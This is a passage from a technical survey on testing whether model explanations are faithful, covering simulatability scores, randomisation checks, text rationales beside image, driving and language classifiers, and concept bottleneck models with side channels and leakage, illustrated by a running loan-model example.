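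*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids leakage by having the observer predict the model's answer to a different, related input. Because an observer who is already accurate has little room to improve, it divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A score of 1 means the explanations make every prediction correct, 0 means they are no help, and a negative score means they mislead.

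The NSG then depends heavily on which related inputs the tester picks. Suppose an observer of the original loan model guesses correctly half the time without an explanation but, given one, predicts approval whenever income is high. If the tester draws the related applicants at random from the lender's files, the observer is right for 90% of them, and the NSG is +0.8. If the tester instead takes each applicant and changes one feature at a time, the observer is right for only 10%, and the NSG is −0.8, even though the model and the explanations are the same.

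*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues for using real records, because artificial edits can produce medically inconsistent patients and changing one feature at a time misses how features combine. It picks records that differ from the original in at most two features. In the loan example, however, real records preserve the correlation between income and postcode, which can benefit an explanation that names the wrong one. Limiting the differences to two features should reduce this problem, since correlated features then change together less often, but it cannot eliminate it.

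The score also depends on the observer. Hase and colleagues acted as the observer on 600 examples, and their example-level scores correlated only moderately with the model's (0.29). *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from specially trained models helped weak observers but hurt strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

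### Changing the model

An explanation that describes a model ought to change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on saliency maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after:

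similarity between e(x; trained weights) and e(x; random weights)

The first test compared a trained network's maps with maps from the same network with random weights. The second compared them with maps from the same network trained on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. An explanation method fails if the maps being compared are very similar. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which locates important regions using a late layer, passed. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model, and a person inspecting them would probably have found them convincing.

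For a network with two heads, the result depends on which weights the tester randomises. Randomising the trunk changes the features that both heads read, so a parallel explanation will change and pass the test. Randomising only the decision head leaves the explanation unchanged. If the lender swapped the decision head's weights, so that score = 0.8 × income + 0.2 × postcode, the explanation head would still give the same reasons, which would now be correct only by luck.

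Text explanations allow a more informative version of the test, in which the tester gives the model a known new way of deciding. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two 2024 language models, to give chosen weights to the attributes of each option. The weights the fine-tuned models then reported correlated meaningfully with the weights guiding their choices. Reports from the original models barely did (0.10 and −0.01), so the fine-tuned models could not have been guessing from general knowledge. This is good evidence that the reports draw on information inside the model, but it doesn't show whether any choice depends on a report.

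Passing a randomisation test is weak evidence that an explanation is correct. The review of evaluation methods calls it necessary but not sufficient, and *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that a map of pure noise does very well, since two samples of noise never resemble each other. An accurate map may also do badly, because randomising a few layers can leave much of the model's behaviour intact. Many networks have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. In one such network, the outputs before and after randomising a layer remained clearly correlated, so an accurate explanation should stay similar too. Guided Backpropagation, which does badly on this test, beat plain gradients when Binder and colleagues covered up the pixels that each method had marked as important.

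### Thirty thousand small networks

In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023) studied 30,000 trained image classifiers instead of comparing one trained network with one random one. Other researchers had trained these classifiers, each with three layers and 4,970 weights, on four standard datasets with randomly chosen settings, or hyperparameters, such as the optimiser and the method of initialising the weights. The hyperparameters are a common cause of the prediction and the explanation because they determine the trained model that produces both.

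For an image x and two settings h and h′, the effects of the change are

effect on prediction = Y_h(x) − Y_h′(x)
effect on explanation = E_h(x) − E_h′(x)

In practice, Karimi and colleagues replaced the subtraction with a distance suited to images and averaged over the other settings. They then asked whether the settings that changed the prediction most also changed the explanation most. As a reference, they used an "explanation" that copies the prediction, so the two effects correlate perfectly.

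None of the four saliency methods came close to that reference. The correlation for plain gradients and Integrated Gradients was higher in more accurate models, but only moderate. Karimi and colleagues measured how much of the influence ran through the prediction by shuffling the predictions, recomputing the explanations, and checking how far the correlation fell. By this measure, the gap between the saliency methods and the reference widened as models became more accurate. For Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, most of the influence bypassed the prediction. Grad-CAM had passed the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues.

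Karimi and colleagues call this concerning because accurate models are the ones people deploy. The finding shows that an explanation can vary for reasons that have little to do with the prediction, but it is less clear whether this is a fault. Two models can make the same prediction for different reasons. Faithful explanations should then differ between the models, but the reference explanation would stay the same. Accurate models agree on most predictions, so such cases should be more common among them. The study also covers only one small architecture, and Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that its split between direct and indirect influence is an approximation.

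### How the tests go wrong

Edits that look nothing like the training data can produce an effect that is absent in normal use, because a model may change its output simply when the input is strange, such as a nonsensical explanation, a half-erased sentence or a picture with a grey square in it. When Siegel and colleagues inserted random words in their 2025 study, they kept only the 5% of insertions that another model judged most natural, because even the top 20% contained many odd sentences. One of the insertions they kept described a building as "greyish", and it changed a model's answer on whether a man was outdoors from "neutral" (99.8%) to "entailment" (93.8%). The explanation did not mention the word, so it is classed as unfaithful under the test. But Atanasova and colleagues point out that an insertion may shift the model's attention to another part of the input, in which case the word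 is not the real reason for the change. For masks, evaluators such as EVAL-X reduce the problem because they are trained on partly hidden inputs.

Redundant routes cause the opposite error. Suppose a lender's model takes a majority vote among the explanation, the applicant's declared income and a payslip, which normally all agree. Reversing any one of the three leaves the decision unchanged, because the other two outvote it. A tester who makes one edit at a time will therefore conclude that none of them affects the decision. Reversing the explanation and the payslip together changes every decision, so the tester needs to edit routes in combination when the graph contains several.

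Common causes mislead any test that only observes. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, treat the classifier f and the explainer e as two separate functions of the input, which is parallel wiring, and define consistency as the chance that two inputs with the same explanation also get the same prediction:

consistency = Pr[f(x′) = f(x), given e(x′) = e(x)]

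For the loan model this is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which is high even though the explanation names the wrong factor. In the city where income and postcode are unrelated, the score falls to 0.5. Dasgupta and colleagues note that their measures depend on the data and may need recalculating wherever someone uses the system. Robustness equivalence adds noise to a model and checks whether its predictions and explanations get worse together. It has a similar weakness, because damage to a shared trunk can harm both heads.

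### Which test answers which question

| Test | Question it answers | Can a parallel explanation pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the computation graph | Could the explanation influence the decision at all? | No |
| Edit the explanation | Does its meaning influence the decision on these inputs? | No |
| Edit the input | Does the explanation reflect the changes that move the decision? | Yes |
| Remove or keep the highlighted input | Does the model's confidence rest on the highlighted part? | Yes |
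| Simulatability | Does the explanation help this observer predict the model? | Yes |
| Randomise or vary the model | Does the explanation change when the model changes? | Yes, unless only the decision head changes |

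## Text rationales generated beside a classifier or driving controller

### Captions that justify a label

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) built one of the first systems to explain a deep image classifier in sentences. Their generator, described in *Generating Visual Explanations*, covers 200 species of North American birds and is built on top of an existing classifier. They distinguished two kinds of explanation. An "introspection" explanation describes how the network reached its output, for example by naming an internal filter with a high activation. A "justification" describes how the visible evidence fits the output, as in "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes". They chose justification because they considered it more useful to people who don't know how computer vision works.

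The generator receives features from the classifier's second-to-last layer along with the predicted species, so it sits downstream of the decision. One part of its training is ordinary imitation of sentences people wrote about each photo. The other part samples a whole sentence, passes it to a separate text classifier, and rewards the generator according to the probability that the text classifier gives to the correct species C:

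L = L_imitation − λ · E[p(C | sentence)]

This pushes the generator towards field marks that distinguish species. Neither term refers to what the image classifier responded to, and C is the true species even when the classifier picked another. Hendricks and colleagues also stress that the people who wrote the training sentences described birds and were not asked to explain a classification.

Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences from five versions of the system on 91 photos. The full version had the best average rank, 2.78, where random ordering would give 3. The runner-up, at 2.92, received only the species name and produced the same sentence for every bird of that species. A version that received only the photo averaged 3.11. The experts apparently rewarded general knowledge of the species, the kind found in a field guide.

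Hendricks and colleagues then deliberately gave the generator the wrong species. When a cliff swallow or a Baltimore oriole was labelled a painted bunting, the generator mentioned colours that were not in the photo, although for the oriole it stayed fairly close to the bird's real yellow-orange. If the classifier made the same mistake, the user would read a fluent justification based partly on plumage the bird doesn't have. *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision* (2017) describes the method as "post-hoc rationalizations", which seems fair.

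### A parallel branch for questions about images

Li, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *VQA-E*, built a system that is parallel in the strict sense. It answers questions about photos. The network encodes the question as a vector q and the relevant parts of the photo as a vector v, and combines them by multiplying element by element:

h = ReLU(W_q q) ⊙ ReLU(W_v v)

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. One head reads h and scores 3,129 possible answers. Another reads h and writes a sentence. Neither sees the other's output, and training adds their two losses together.

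A program produced the target explanations by merging each question and answer with an existing caption of the photo. The caption writers had never seen the questions. The program produced explanations for about 270,000 question-answer pairs, 41% of the original collection. The results were weakest for questions about feelings, common sense or behaviour, where captions rarely contain the reason for the answer.

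The most informative result comes from a version with no answer head. Its explanations scored 84.1 on CIDEr, which measures overlap with reference sentences and gives extra weight to rare phrases. The full system scored 93.1. Because a network that never answers the question can reach about 90% of the full system's score, CIDEr provides very little evidence about whether an explanation describes a decision.

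Training the explanation branch did affect the answers. Accuracy rose from 61.78% to 63.51% when the network also learned to explain, and fell to 58.74% when the "explanations" were randomly chosen captions of the same photo. Li, Tao and colleagues take this as evidence that explaining, not just describing, makes the network use the image properly. They may be right about the effect of training, but these figures don't measure the accuracy of any particular explanation.

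### A driving controller and its commentator

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) tried to tie the text to the driving controller's internal state. Their research prototype predates current driving models, some of which write out reasoning before they act, but the paper remains the clearest comparison of explanations that are tied to the controller's state with ones that aren't.

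The controller works in three steps:

1. A convolutional network takes the four latest dashcam frames and turns them into a grid of 12 × 20 cells, with 64 numbers describing each cell.
2. An attention layer gives each cell i a weight αᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and computes a summary y = Σ αᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the cell's description.
3. A recurrent network combines the summary with its memory of earlier moments and outputs an acceleration and a change of course.

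A cell with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to y, so the attention map roughly shows what could have influenced the command. Kim and colleagues trained the controller to imitate human drivers. An optional penalty, weighted by λ_c, concentrates the attention on fewer cells.

They then froze the controller and trained a second recurrent network to write what the car is doing and why, such as "the car slows down" and "because it is about to merge with the busy highway". In every variant, this second network receives the controller's two commands, so it is a downstream explainer. The variants differ in which parts of the input it attends to.

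With **strong alignment**, the generator has no spatial attention of its own and reads the controller's summaries y. With **weak alignment**, it computes its own attention map αʲ over the same grid, and pays a penalty for departing from the controller's map αᶜ:

L_a = λ_a Σ αᶜ log(αᶜ / αʲ)

summed over cells and moments. This is the KL divergence from the earlier derivation, now measuring the distance between two maps instead of two distributions over sentences. The third variant, which Kim and colleagues call **rationalization**, has its own map and no penalty.

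Suppose the controller puts weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on a traffic light, a parked car and the pavement, and the generator puts 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 on them. The divergence is 0.7 ln 7 − 0.1 ln 7, or about 1.17, and it drops to zero if the generator copies the controller's weights. But the penalty aligns only the location of attention. The controller could respond to the colour of the light while the generator uses the light only as a sign that there is a junction, and the two maps would still match perfectly. Kim and colleagues also note that attended regions, even those with high weights, may have no causal effect on the controller. They report that earlier work cut the highlighted pixels by about 60% by filtering out such regions, but they left that filtering for later.

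### Reasons written by people who watched the video

The reasons in the BDD-X dataset came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who watched dashcam videos of human drivers and imagined themselves as driving instructors. For each action, they typed what the driver was doing and why. The dataset covers 6,984 videos, 77 hours of driving and more than 26,000 annotated actions.

A driver acted, a worker guessed the driver's reasons, and a network later learned to imitate the driver. The text describes the worker's guess. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the annotations post-hoc rationalizations and adding that nobody can currently obtain a human account of what the controller was "thinking".

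Here are the scores for the "why" part of the text. The first row is a standard video captioner that doesn't receive the controller's commands. In the last column, an explanation counts as correct only if at least two of three judges rated it correct.

| Variant | λ_c | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CIDEr-D | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video captioner | – | 6.3 | 11.2 | 53.4 | – |
| Rationalization | 0 | 6.5 | 12.0 | 62.0 | 64.0% |
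| Strong alignment | 0 | 7.0 | 12.1 | 62.2 | – |
| Strong alignment | 10 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 63.4 | – |
| Strong alignment | 100 | 7.1 | 12.2 | 66.1 | 62.4% |
| Weak alignment | 0 | 7.0 | 12.1 | 64.2 | – |
| Weak alignment | 10 | 7.0 | 12.3 | 68.6 | – |
| Weak alignment | 100 | 7.3 | 12.2 | 69.5 | 66.0% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that alignment helps, and every aligned variant does beat rationalization on the automatic measures. However, the headline gap of 7.5 CIDEr points is misleading because it compares a weakly aligned generator on a controller with concentrated attention (λ_c = 100) to a rationalizing generator on a controller without it (λ_c = 0). With λ_c at 0 throughout, strong alignment adds 0.2 points and weak alignment adds 2.2. Concentrating the attention also raises the controller's average acceleration error from 2.29 to 2.68 m/s². The commentary can't affect the driving once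 the controller is frozen, but training the controller with concentrated attention to improve the commentary does.

The human ratings are closer still. Weak alignment and rationalization differ by five of the 250 clips judged, which could easily be chance. Strong alignment, the variant most directly tied to the controller, came last. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller may attend to places that could matter but happen to be empty, such as a spot where a stop sign might have been, and that this confuses the generator. If so, strong alignment was rated lower because it followed the controller more closely.

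Both kinds of score measure plausibility and are weak evidence of faithfulness. If the controller had learned to brake for shadows, "because there is a shadow on the road" would be faithful but would score badly against explanations from workers who wrote about traffic. Much of a reason can also be predicted from the action alone. When two workers described an action in identical words, their reasons scored 200.7 on CIDEr against each other, and a reason taken from a different video with the same action still scored 136.7. A generator that receives the controller's commands can use this to raise its score without any information about why the controller issued them.

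In a more suggestive published example, the controller attended to a vehicle ahead, and the aligned generators wrote that the car in front was moving slowly. The rationalizing generator missed the vehicle and wrote that the car was turning right. A test would be to erase the vehicle from the video and check whether the command changes and the explanation stops mentioning the vehicle.

More recent work also suggests that access to a model's internals isn't enough to make explanations faithful. *CAuSE* fine-tuned a language model on pairs of classifier features and explanations, roughly the strong-alignment method, and found that faithfulness was poor until it added losses that tied the explainer to the classifier's causal behaviour.

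### Putting the answer and explanation in one generator

Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022) argued in *NLX-GPT* that when a separate model explains a task model's answer, the explanation has no connection to the reasoning that produced the answer, because the two models are independent. They therefore removed the task model. A single small text generator, a compressed version of GPT-2, reads features from a frozen image encoder and writes the answer and the explanation as one sentence, such as "yes because the ground is wet and people are using umbrellas". They describe the explanation as "intrinsic" to the reasoning behind the answer because one network produces both the answer and the explanation.

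The objection is sound, but the remedy doesn't meet it. The generator writes from left to right, so the probability it gives to a whole output splits into

p(answer, explanation | x) = p(answer | x) × p(explanation | x, answer)

The explanation does not appear in the first factor, so the answer is fixed before the explanation is generated, just as it was with two models. The difference is that both factors now use the same weights. The two steps can therefore share a computation, but each is trained only to predict the right words.

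Sammani and colleagues themselves supply the best counterexample to the idea that the explanation is intrinsic to the reasoning. They point out that their generator can explain any outside model's answer if one inserts that answer after the question, and they call this a special case of their method. Here the reasoning took place in another network, so the explanation cannot be intrinsic to it. Yet the generator produces a reason in the same way as for its own answers, by continuing the text after the answer.

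The evaluation doesn't settle the matter either. A separate language model, trained to recover the answer from the question and the explanation, succeeded for 77.8% of the system's explanations on one set of questions about photos, compared with 86.4% of human explanations. On a second set, where the system judges whether a photo supports a statement, the figures were 73.4% and 93.1%. This measures whether the explanation fits the answer. Human raters gave the system 83.2 out of 100 on the first set and the best two-model system 71.5, but on the second set the scores were 67.4 and 68.9. The raters saw only examples where the answer was correct. An explanation that just describes the photo will usually suit a correct answer, so the ratings left out the cases that could show an explanation was disconnected from the decision.

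In one published failure, the model was asked whether it was raining and wrote "no because the ground is wet and the sky is grey", though the explanation is good evidence for the opposite answer. Sammani and colleagues report seeing correct explanations with wrong answers and the reverse, and say that giving answer words more weight in training didn't help.

### Pipelines and joint models

To make the label depend on the rationale, one can instead use a pipeline, in which one model writes a rationale and a second model predicts the label from the rationale alone. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) compared this design with a joint model, using T5-Base, which has 220 million weights and is very small by today's standards.

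The experiments used two collections of human-written reasons, e-SNLI and CoS-E. In e-SNLI, the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. CoS-E has multiple-choice commonsense questions, with three options in version 1.0 and five in version 1.11. The joint model writes the label, then the word "explanation:", then the rationale. As in NLX-GPT, the label can't depend on the rationale because the label comes first.

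| | e-SNLI | CoS-E 1.0 | CoS-E 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, label only | 90.95% | 69.16% | 61.75% |
| Accuracy, joint model | 90.81% | 64.84% | 55.61% |
| Accuracy, pipeline | 89.11% | 53.47% | 45.45% |
| Rationale quality, human | +7.77 | +21.26 | +19.09 |
| Rationale quality, joint model | −0.86 | −6.21 | −6.06 |
| Rationale quality, pipeline | −1.63 | −12.11 | −12.77 |

Rationale quality here means how many percentage points a rationale adds to another model's accuracy at predicting the correct label. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that a rationale that accurately reflects a model's wrong answer also lowers the score, so the negative values don't necessarily mean the explanations are bad.

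On commonsense questions, the pipeline scores more than ten points below the joint model, despite having twice as many weights. On e-SNLI in 2018, the dataset's creators had already got 83.96% from a joint recurrent network and 81.71% from a pipeline. One reason for the gap is that the pipeline's first model must implicitly work out the answer before it can justify it, but isn't trained to do so. Another is that human reasons are rarely self-contained. Asked what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, one annotator gave the reason that this "usually" indicates a good time. A model that sees only the reason and the answer options doesn't know what was asked. Even with human rationales, adding the question back raised accuracy from 68.63% to 80.84% on CoS-E 1.11, and from 97.67% to 98.72% on e-SNLI, whose annotators were told to write self-contained reasons.

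The joint model is more accurate than the design that guarantees dependence between labels and rationales, but it lacks that guarantee. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore proposed two tests of whether the joint model's labels and rationales are at least associated inside the network.

### Noise and shared input words

To test robustness equivalence, Wiegreffe and colleagues added random noise to the numbers that represent the input words and raised its variance in steps of 5. If the labels collapsed while the rationales stayed good, or the reverse, the two would be unlikely to come from the same mechanism. On CoS-E 1.0, both were stable up to a variance of 15. Label accuracy fell most steeply between 15 and 20, and rationale quality was lowest at 20. At 15, the model still answered the hamburger question with "have fun" and gave a sensible reason. At 20, it produced no valid answer, and its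 explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Results on the other two datasets were similar, and the model passed the test.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. At high noise, accuracy fell to zero, below the one in three expected from guessing, because the model stopped producing the marker between label and rationale and its output became unreadable. At that point it could no longer write text at all. The model also writes the rationale after the label, so when the label is garbled, the rationale has to continue from garbled text. Either effect would make the label and rationale fail together, regardless of what the rationale said about the label.

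The other test, feature importance agreement, asks whether the two outputs rely on the same input words. It has four steps:

1. Use gradients to score how strongly each input word affects the label, and separately how strongly it affects the rationale.
2. Hide the top 10%, 20% or 30% of words by one of these scores, in both the training and the test data.
3. Train a new model on the reduced text.
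4. Measure the damage to the *other* output, and compare it with the damage from hiding the same number of random words.

Wiegreffe and colleagues first checked that hiding words important for the label lowers label accuracy more than hiding random words does, and that hiding words important for the rationale likewise does more damage to the rationale. They then swapped the two sets of words. Hiding the words important for the rationale lowered label accuracy more than hiding random words, though less than hiding the words important for the label. Hiding the words important for the label also damaged the rationales more than hiding random words. These results held on all three datasets, so the model passed this test too.

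### Why passing is necessary but not sufficient

The lender's original explanation head would fail the second test, because the lender's decisions depend on postcode and the head's explanations depend on income. If a system fails, its decisions and explanations respond to different things, so the explanations can't be trusted as accounts of the decisions.

Passing the two tests rules out much less than failing them. Suppose the lender's explanation head instead wrote "short commute" for a favoured postcode and "long commute" for an unfavoured one. The decision and the explanation would then both depend on postcode, so hiding the postcode would harm both, and adding noise to it would disrupt both at about the same noise level. The model would pass both tests with a false explanation, since commuting plays no part in the score.

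Wiegreffe and colleagues also point out that a large network trained both to label and to imitate human reasons may learn to do each well "without having to rely on shared information in its parameters". In the hamburger case, answering well and giving good reasons both require the words "hamburger" and "friends", so two unconnected networks could show the same sensitivity. For this reason, they call their measurements a necessary sanity check and describe the joint models as having the potential for faithful rationales. The worry has grown since 2020, because today's models are thousands of times larger and much better at both tasks.

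### Agreement between label and rationale in newer systems

Research since then has mostly tried to make the two outputs agree. Hasan and colleagues did this in Reason2Decide, the nurse-helpline system described earlier, by gradually switching from correct labels to the model's own predictions during training.

Agreement improved at every model size. For the smallest model, the score for whether rationales justified the recommendation was 4.26 out of 5, compared with 4.02 and 3.96 for the two baselines. But Hasan and colleagues didn't isolate the cause. When they removed the gradual switch to predicted labels, they didn't report the agreement score. They reported similarity to reference rationales, which barely changed (BLEU fell from 22.74 to 22.59). An 8-billion-parameter language model scored agreement, and they list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation. That model read only the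 outputs, so its scores could measure only whether a rationale fit the recommendation.

*CLSGen* (2026) returns to the two-headed design with a modern language model. One head outputs a probability, and the ordinary text output gives a label in words together with an explanation. There are therefore two decisions to compare with the explanation. A judge model found the explanation and the written label strongly aligned, while the written label and the classification head showed moderate to substantial agreement by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

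κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*CLSGen* treats these results as strong evidence that the explanation is closely aligned with the actual classification. But the strongest agreement is within the generated text, whereas the probability comes from the classification head. Kappa also measures only association. The original loan model's explanations name the wrong feature, yet they match its decisions 90% of the time, against 50% expected by chance, which gives κ = 0.8.

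Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) report the most complete agreement figures, for *READER*, a 1.5-billion-parameter detector of AI-written text. The detector writes a rationale before its verdict, so the rationale could influence the verdict, but the detector could also reach its verdict directly from the original text. GPT-5 wrote the training rationales, and Su and colleagues kept only those that led to the right label. In the finished detector, the side taken in the rationale matched the verdict in every case they examined. They also removed the words "AI" and "human" from the rationales and trained a simple classifier to guess the detector's verdict from the remaining text. The classifier guessed the verdict correctly 99.8% of the time overall, and 97.8% of the time when the detector was wrong.

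Yet the detector was 95.3% accurate with written reasoning and 94.3% accurate when told to give only a verdict. Before the final stage of training, the figures were 81.2% and 71.0%, so the benefit of writing the reasons shrank as the detector improved. This doesn't prove that the verdict ignores a rationale once it is written, which would take an editing test. But it does show that near-perfect agreement is possible even when the model decides almost as well without the explanation. Su and colleagues say that their analysis measures predictiveness and alignment.

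Two of the paper's example rationales count as perfect matches even though they fit the evidence loosely, because the match rate compares a rationale with the verdict and not with the text being examined. In one, READER correctly attributed a film review to AI and cited its conversational phrases, including "you know?", which Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited as a sign of a human author. In the other, READER correctly flagged a short review of cat food, partly on the grounds that it praised taste while emphasising convenience, though the review mentions neither.

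*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) studies models that judge whether an image is persuasive and give reasons. The rationales that models wrote after receiving the correct label were about 92% similar to those they wrote without it, which the paper interprets as a sign that knowing the label had limited influence on the reasons. But the models could also have produced that similarity by writing stock reasons in both cases. A more useful experiment altered the parts of the image that the rationale cited. The models' decisions had a sensitivity of 74.5% to these edits, compared with 53.5% for edits to irrelevant parts. The cited evidence does seem to matter, but most of the 74.5% reflects how easily any edit disturbs the decision, leaving about 21 points for the evidence itself.

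## Concept heads beside the classifier, and concept layers that can be bypassed

Some explanation heads output scores instead of sentences. A concept head gives one score for each item on a fixed list of human-named features, such as "black wings" or "hooked beak", and a high score means the feature is probably present. Scores are much easier to edit than a sentence, because changing one number changes one claim. An expert who notices that a network has missed a bird's black wings can enter the right value and rerun the rest of the network. Whether the predicted species then changes depends on how the concept scores are connected to the classifier.

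### Accuracy often favours the parallel head

Koh and colleagues compared concept bottleneck models with a multi-task baseline on 11,788 photos of birds from 200 species, using 112 yes-or-no concepts. The bottleneck models predict the species from the concept scores alone. In the baseline, the concept head runs parallel to the species classifier, so editing a concept score cannot change the predicted species.

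| Model | Birds misidentified | Can editing a concept change the species? |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-task, with a parallel concept head | 16.2% | No |
| Standard network, trained without concepts | 17.5% | There are none to edit |
| Bottleneck, both stages trained jointly | 19.9% | Yes |
| Bottleneck, concept stage trained first | 24.3% | Yes |

A designer who wants accurate identifications and a list of features to show beside them would choose the multi-task model in the first row, which makes 37 fewer mistakes per thousand birds than the best bottleneck. Both models show users a species and a list of features. The difference appears only when somebody tries to correct a feature, so developers who compare models only on label accuracy and concept accuracy will not notice it.

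The bottleneck can be slightly more accurate than the alternatives. On 36,369 knee X-rays, the jointly trained bottleneck had an average (root-mean-square) error of 0.418 in the arthritis grade, compared with 0.425 for the multi-task model and 0.441 for the standard network. Radiologists use the same ten concepts when they assign the grade, so a network that predicts it from those concepts alone loses little information.

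Rahman and colleagues also chose between versions of *ConceptCoder*, their 2026 code-analysis system, based on performance. They used the sequential version, whose task head receives the predicted concepts, to detect security flaws and the parallel version to predict branches, because each had performed better on its task. As a side effect, a programmer who corrected a concept could change the security verdict but not the branch prediction.

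The sequential version raised the average F1 score for flaw detection across nine language models from 66.32 to 72.15. The models that learned the concepts best also tended to improve most at flaw detection. Magicoder-7B gained 39.71 points in concept recognition and about 10 in flaw detection, while CodeGemma-7B gained 10.28 and 4.72. This pattern does not establish that the verdicts rest on the concepts, because Rahman and colleagues measured concept recognition with a separate classifier that read the trunk's features, and concept training can improve those features whether the wiring is sequential or parallel.

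A bottleneck can far outperform an ordinary network when a simple rule connects the concepts to the label. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) had models check completed Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block that must contain all nine digits. The models could pass uncertain boards to a person, but had to be right on 99% of the rest. The bottleneck model handled 79.8% of boards by itself, while an ordinary network handled 2.6%. Few real tasks have concepts that determine the answer so completely. When the concepts are incomplete, a strict bottleneck loses accuracy, which gives designers a reason to let other information through.

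### Side channels

A side channel is a bypass that designers add on purpose. It carries features without names, z, from the input to the label predictor, alongside the concepts c. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, show that one equation covers the many published variants:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z)

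The sum runs over all values of c and z. The equation doesn't determine how much the last factor depends on c. If the label predictor ignores z, the model is a concept bottleneck. If it ignores c, the concept scores are a parallel explanation, even though the diagram still has an arrow from them to the label.

To find out where a model lies between these extremes, Debot and Marra run it a second time with the side channel disabled. They replace p(z | x) with p(z), the average over the training data, so that z no longer depends on the input. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs on which the two runs agree:

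SIS = Pr[prediction with the side channel = prediction without it]

They tested several designs on celebrity photos and on a task of adding two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, including flexible models on the addition task, where the two digits are the concepts and fully determine the sum. Ordinary training doesn't discourage a model from using a side channel, so it may rely on one it doesn't need.

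Some models need the side channel because their final layer is too simple to combine the concepts. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present. A weighted sum of the concepts cannot compute this, but it can if the side channel supplies two extra features, "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". The model then looks transparent because its last step is a simple sum, even though the side channel has already combined the concepts.

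Debot and Marra's remedy is a training penalty that grows when the two runs give different probabilities. The penalty can lower performance only slightly. A model with a linear final layer that judged whether a face was young scored 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it, while its largest weights moved from unnamed features to concepts such as grey hair. On the addition task, however, models with a linear final layer could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both.

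A model can get a high SIS even when its explanation has no effect on its decisions, as the earlier loan model with a bypass shows. That model computed 0.3 × explanation + 0.7 × postcode and approved scores above 0.5, and reversing the explanation never changed a decision. Half of its applicants have a favoured postcode, so disabling the postcode route means replacing postcode with its average, 0.5. The loan score is then 0.65 when the explanation is "income is high" and 0.35 when it is "income is low", so the explanation now determines the decision. Because income and postcode agree for 90% of applicants, the decisions with and without the postcode route also agree for 90%, which gives an SIS of 0.9. The SIS would fall to 0.5 in the city where income and postcode are unrelated. A high SIS therefore shows that the concepts could have produced most of the same predictions, but only an editing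 test can show whether they did.

Small samples also make the score less certain than Debot and Marra suggest. For a measured score of 60% on 1,000 inputs, they give a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality they cite yields roughly 56% to 64%.

Side-channel dropout is a cruder remedy. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, switch off the whole side channel at random during training, with probability p, so that the network has to learn to manage without it. They then estimate how much each channel contributes to the model's predictive performance, φ_c for the concepts and φ_z for the side channel, and compute

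concept channel importance = φ_c / (φ_c + φ_z)

More dropout raised this figure and made editing concepts improve accuracy more. Heavy dropout reduced accuracy slightly when the set of concepts was complete, but with an incomplete set, accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary network even when p was nearly 1.

The details of that second result are less encouraging. One of the tests used photos of clothing with eight concepts, including "tops", which covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. The model scored 92.43% with its side channel and 57.10% when Kalampalikis and colleagues built it without one. They found that the side channel's output varied a lot for shirts and T-shirts but hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which the concepts can identify. Dropout had confined the side channel to cases where the concepts can't identify the garment. That is an improvement, and it shows an auditor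 which cases to examine. But editing the eight concepts could not correct the model when it mistakes a pullover for a T-shirt.

Debot and Marra also tried dropout, and found that it increased independence only up to the point where accuracy would have begun to fall.

### Leakage

A bottleneck can also fail without a side channel, through what researchers call leakage. Concept scores are usually fractions, and small differences between them can carry information unrelated to the concept.

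Suppose the lender builds a strict bottleneck. The decision head receives only one number, the score for "income is high", but the decisions it has to learn depend on postcode. Joint training could produce the following scores.

| Income | Postcode | Income score | Decision | Score after an expert confirms income | New decision | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Approve | 0.9 | Approve | 45% |
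| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | Refuse | 0.9 | Approve | 5% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | Approve | 0.1 | Refuse | 5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | Refuse | 0.1 | Refuse | 45% |

If a score above 0.5 means "high income", the concept is correct for every applicant. But the decision head has learned to approve scores near 0.9 or 0.4 and refuse scores near 0.6 or 0.1, so its decisions depend entirely on postcode.

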